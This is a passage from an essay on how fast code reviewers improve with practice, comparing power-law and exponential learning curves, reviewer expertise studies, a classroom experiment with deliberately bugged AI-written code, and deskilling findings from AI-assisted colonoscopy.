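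Suppose an engineer has reviewed 500 changes, and her time per change follows the power law with b at 0.3. She'll be twice as fast after 5,000 changes, but ten times as fast only after more than a million. At 20 changes a day and 250 working days a year, reaching a million would take her about 215 years. With b at 0.4, becoming ten times as fast would take about 32 years.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the power law may not describe individuals. Newell and Rosenbloom popularised it in 1981 after finding that it fitted 15 experiments better than an exponential curve. But they had averaged the participants' times in each experiment. If some people learn fast and soon stop improving while others learn slowly, the average time keeps falling slowly long after the fast learners have levelled off. The average can then look like a power law even if nobody follows one.

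Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, fitted curves to individual people's data from 17 experiments, and an exponential curve came out best in 15. Its basic form is:

time = floor + β × e^(−rN)

The floor is the fastest the person will ever be, β is the amount by which practice can reduce the time, and r is the rate of learning. Each attempt removes the same fraction of the improvement that remains, so people approach the floor fairly soon. (In most of the experiments, the best curve also allowed for a slow start.)

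The predicted gain from practice depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. For one person learning a sequence of key presses, the exponential curve put the typical time at 6.3 seconds on the first attempt and 1.71 seconds after long practice, a gain of 3.7 times. A power law fitted to the same data put the times at 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, a gain of about 145 times, but the researchers considered both of those times implausible. For one person doing arithmetic with letters, the exponential curve gave a gain of 6.8 times. These curves describe only how fast people gave correct answers, so they don't show whether errors rose or fell.

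Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, reached a different conclusion from 25,280 learning curves from an online brain-training service. The averages followed a single power law almost perfectly, but individual curves fitted better as several power laws joined together. Typically, a person's improvement slowed, then their scores dropped briefly before rising above the old level. Donner and Hardy infer that people switch to better strategies. Neither study supports a single power law for each person, but this one leaves more room for large gains, since someone who has stopped improving may only need a better method, like the one people got in a minute from the sheet about chicks.

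Reading time limits how much any method can speed up the review of code that somebody has to read in full. At the reading speeds that Long and colleagues cite, an expert who understood every line instantly, which no real reviewer does, would be 6 to 12 times faster than the traditional review pace.

### Reviewers who know the code

Reviewers improve quickly as they become familiar with a program. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that when engineers at Microsoft reviewed a part of the code for the first time, the programmers who wrote the changes found only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. This rose to about 67% by the third review of the same part, and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth.

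A doubling in three reviews is impressive, but the improvement then stops, which looks more like a learning curve that levels off than a power law that continues indefinitely. The doubling is also in useful comments, and only about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, so a reviewer could give much more helpful advice about naming and structure without catching any more faults. And engineers who reviewed the same code three times may have been more interested in it, or better suited to reviewing it, than those who reviewed it once.

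Other research gives more weight to general experience. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) describes a finding that a reviewer's coding experience did most to make comments useful, while having written or reviewed the particular file made no significant difference. The disagreement matters to a firm that wants to move reviewers between projects, because they would keep their general experience but lose their familiarity with the code. It may be partly statistical, since experienced programmers often know the code too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

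*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that Porter and colleagues found reviewers' expertise to be the best predictor of how many defects a review would find. This doesn't prove that practice produced the expertise, because talented programmers may be better reviewers from the start. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people with a larger working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code. Knowing the program might partly make up for a smaller working memory, by letting the reviewer remember those places as one familiar chunk.

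These findings are about the quality of reviews and don't show how much faster an experienced reviewer works. An expert might take as long as a novice but find more problems, which would be valuable but wouldn't make each review faster.

### Practising on AI errors

Experience with code doesn't seem to make errors in AI-written programs easy to spot. According to *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), earlier studies found that both novices and experts had difficulty spotting them. Training on such errors might help, and an experiment at the University of Auckland shows one way to provide it.

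Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in a first programming course. The students described a task to a language model, which wrote the program. If the program passed hidden tests, the system had the model insert a small, realistic bug and checked that the program still ran but failed a test. Students could then edit the code or write a new prompt, but because the system put a bug in nearly every correct answer, they usually had to repair the code themselves.

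When the bug was planted, students were more likely to edit the code and to succeed on their next attempt than when their own prompt had led to the failure. Many said afterwards that they had become more careful about checking AI output. But Pădurean and colleagues studied how students responded to bugs and what they thought they had learned, so the results don't show that the students got better at finding errors in new code.

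The exercise was also easier than real review because students knew from the tests that the program was wrong, and often had an example of the failure. They practised finding the cause of a known problem, whereas a reviewer of good AI output first has to suspect a problem when there usually isn't one. Short bursts of practice with common, known faults have helped people who search for rare targets. A firm could combine that kind of practice with the exercise by mixing sound programs with faulty ones and hiding the test results until the reviewer has decided whether each program is sound.

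### Losing the skill

Working with AI could also make people worse at checking without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and software can draw a box around anything suspicious. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to Sánchez's review, in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

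A fall of six percentage points is large, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Sánchez points out that nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or detection may have changed for another reason, such as the season. But the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

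| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse after using the software than before. So the software didn't noticeably weaken or improve the doctors' own skill.

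Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite a study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, a habit that might carry over to the next patient. But the Norwegian trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

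Software reviewers are more like the Polish doctors, since most use AI on some changes and not on others, and few will ever stop using it. A loss of skill would matter most when the AI reviewer misses a fault that only the person can then catch. A firm could test for this loss by giving reviewers a few changes with planted faults every month, with the AI review switched off, and comparing their miss rates over time. The tests would also give reviewers some practice.
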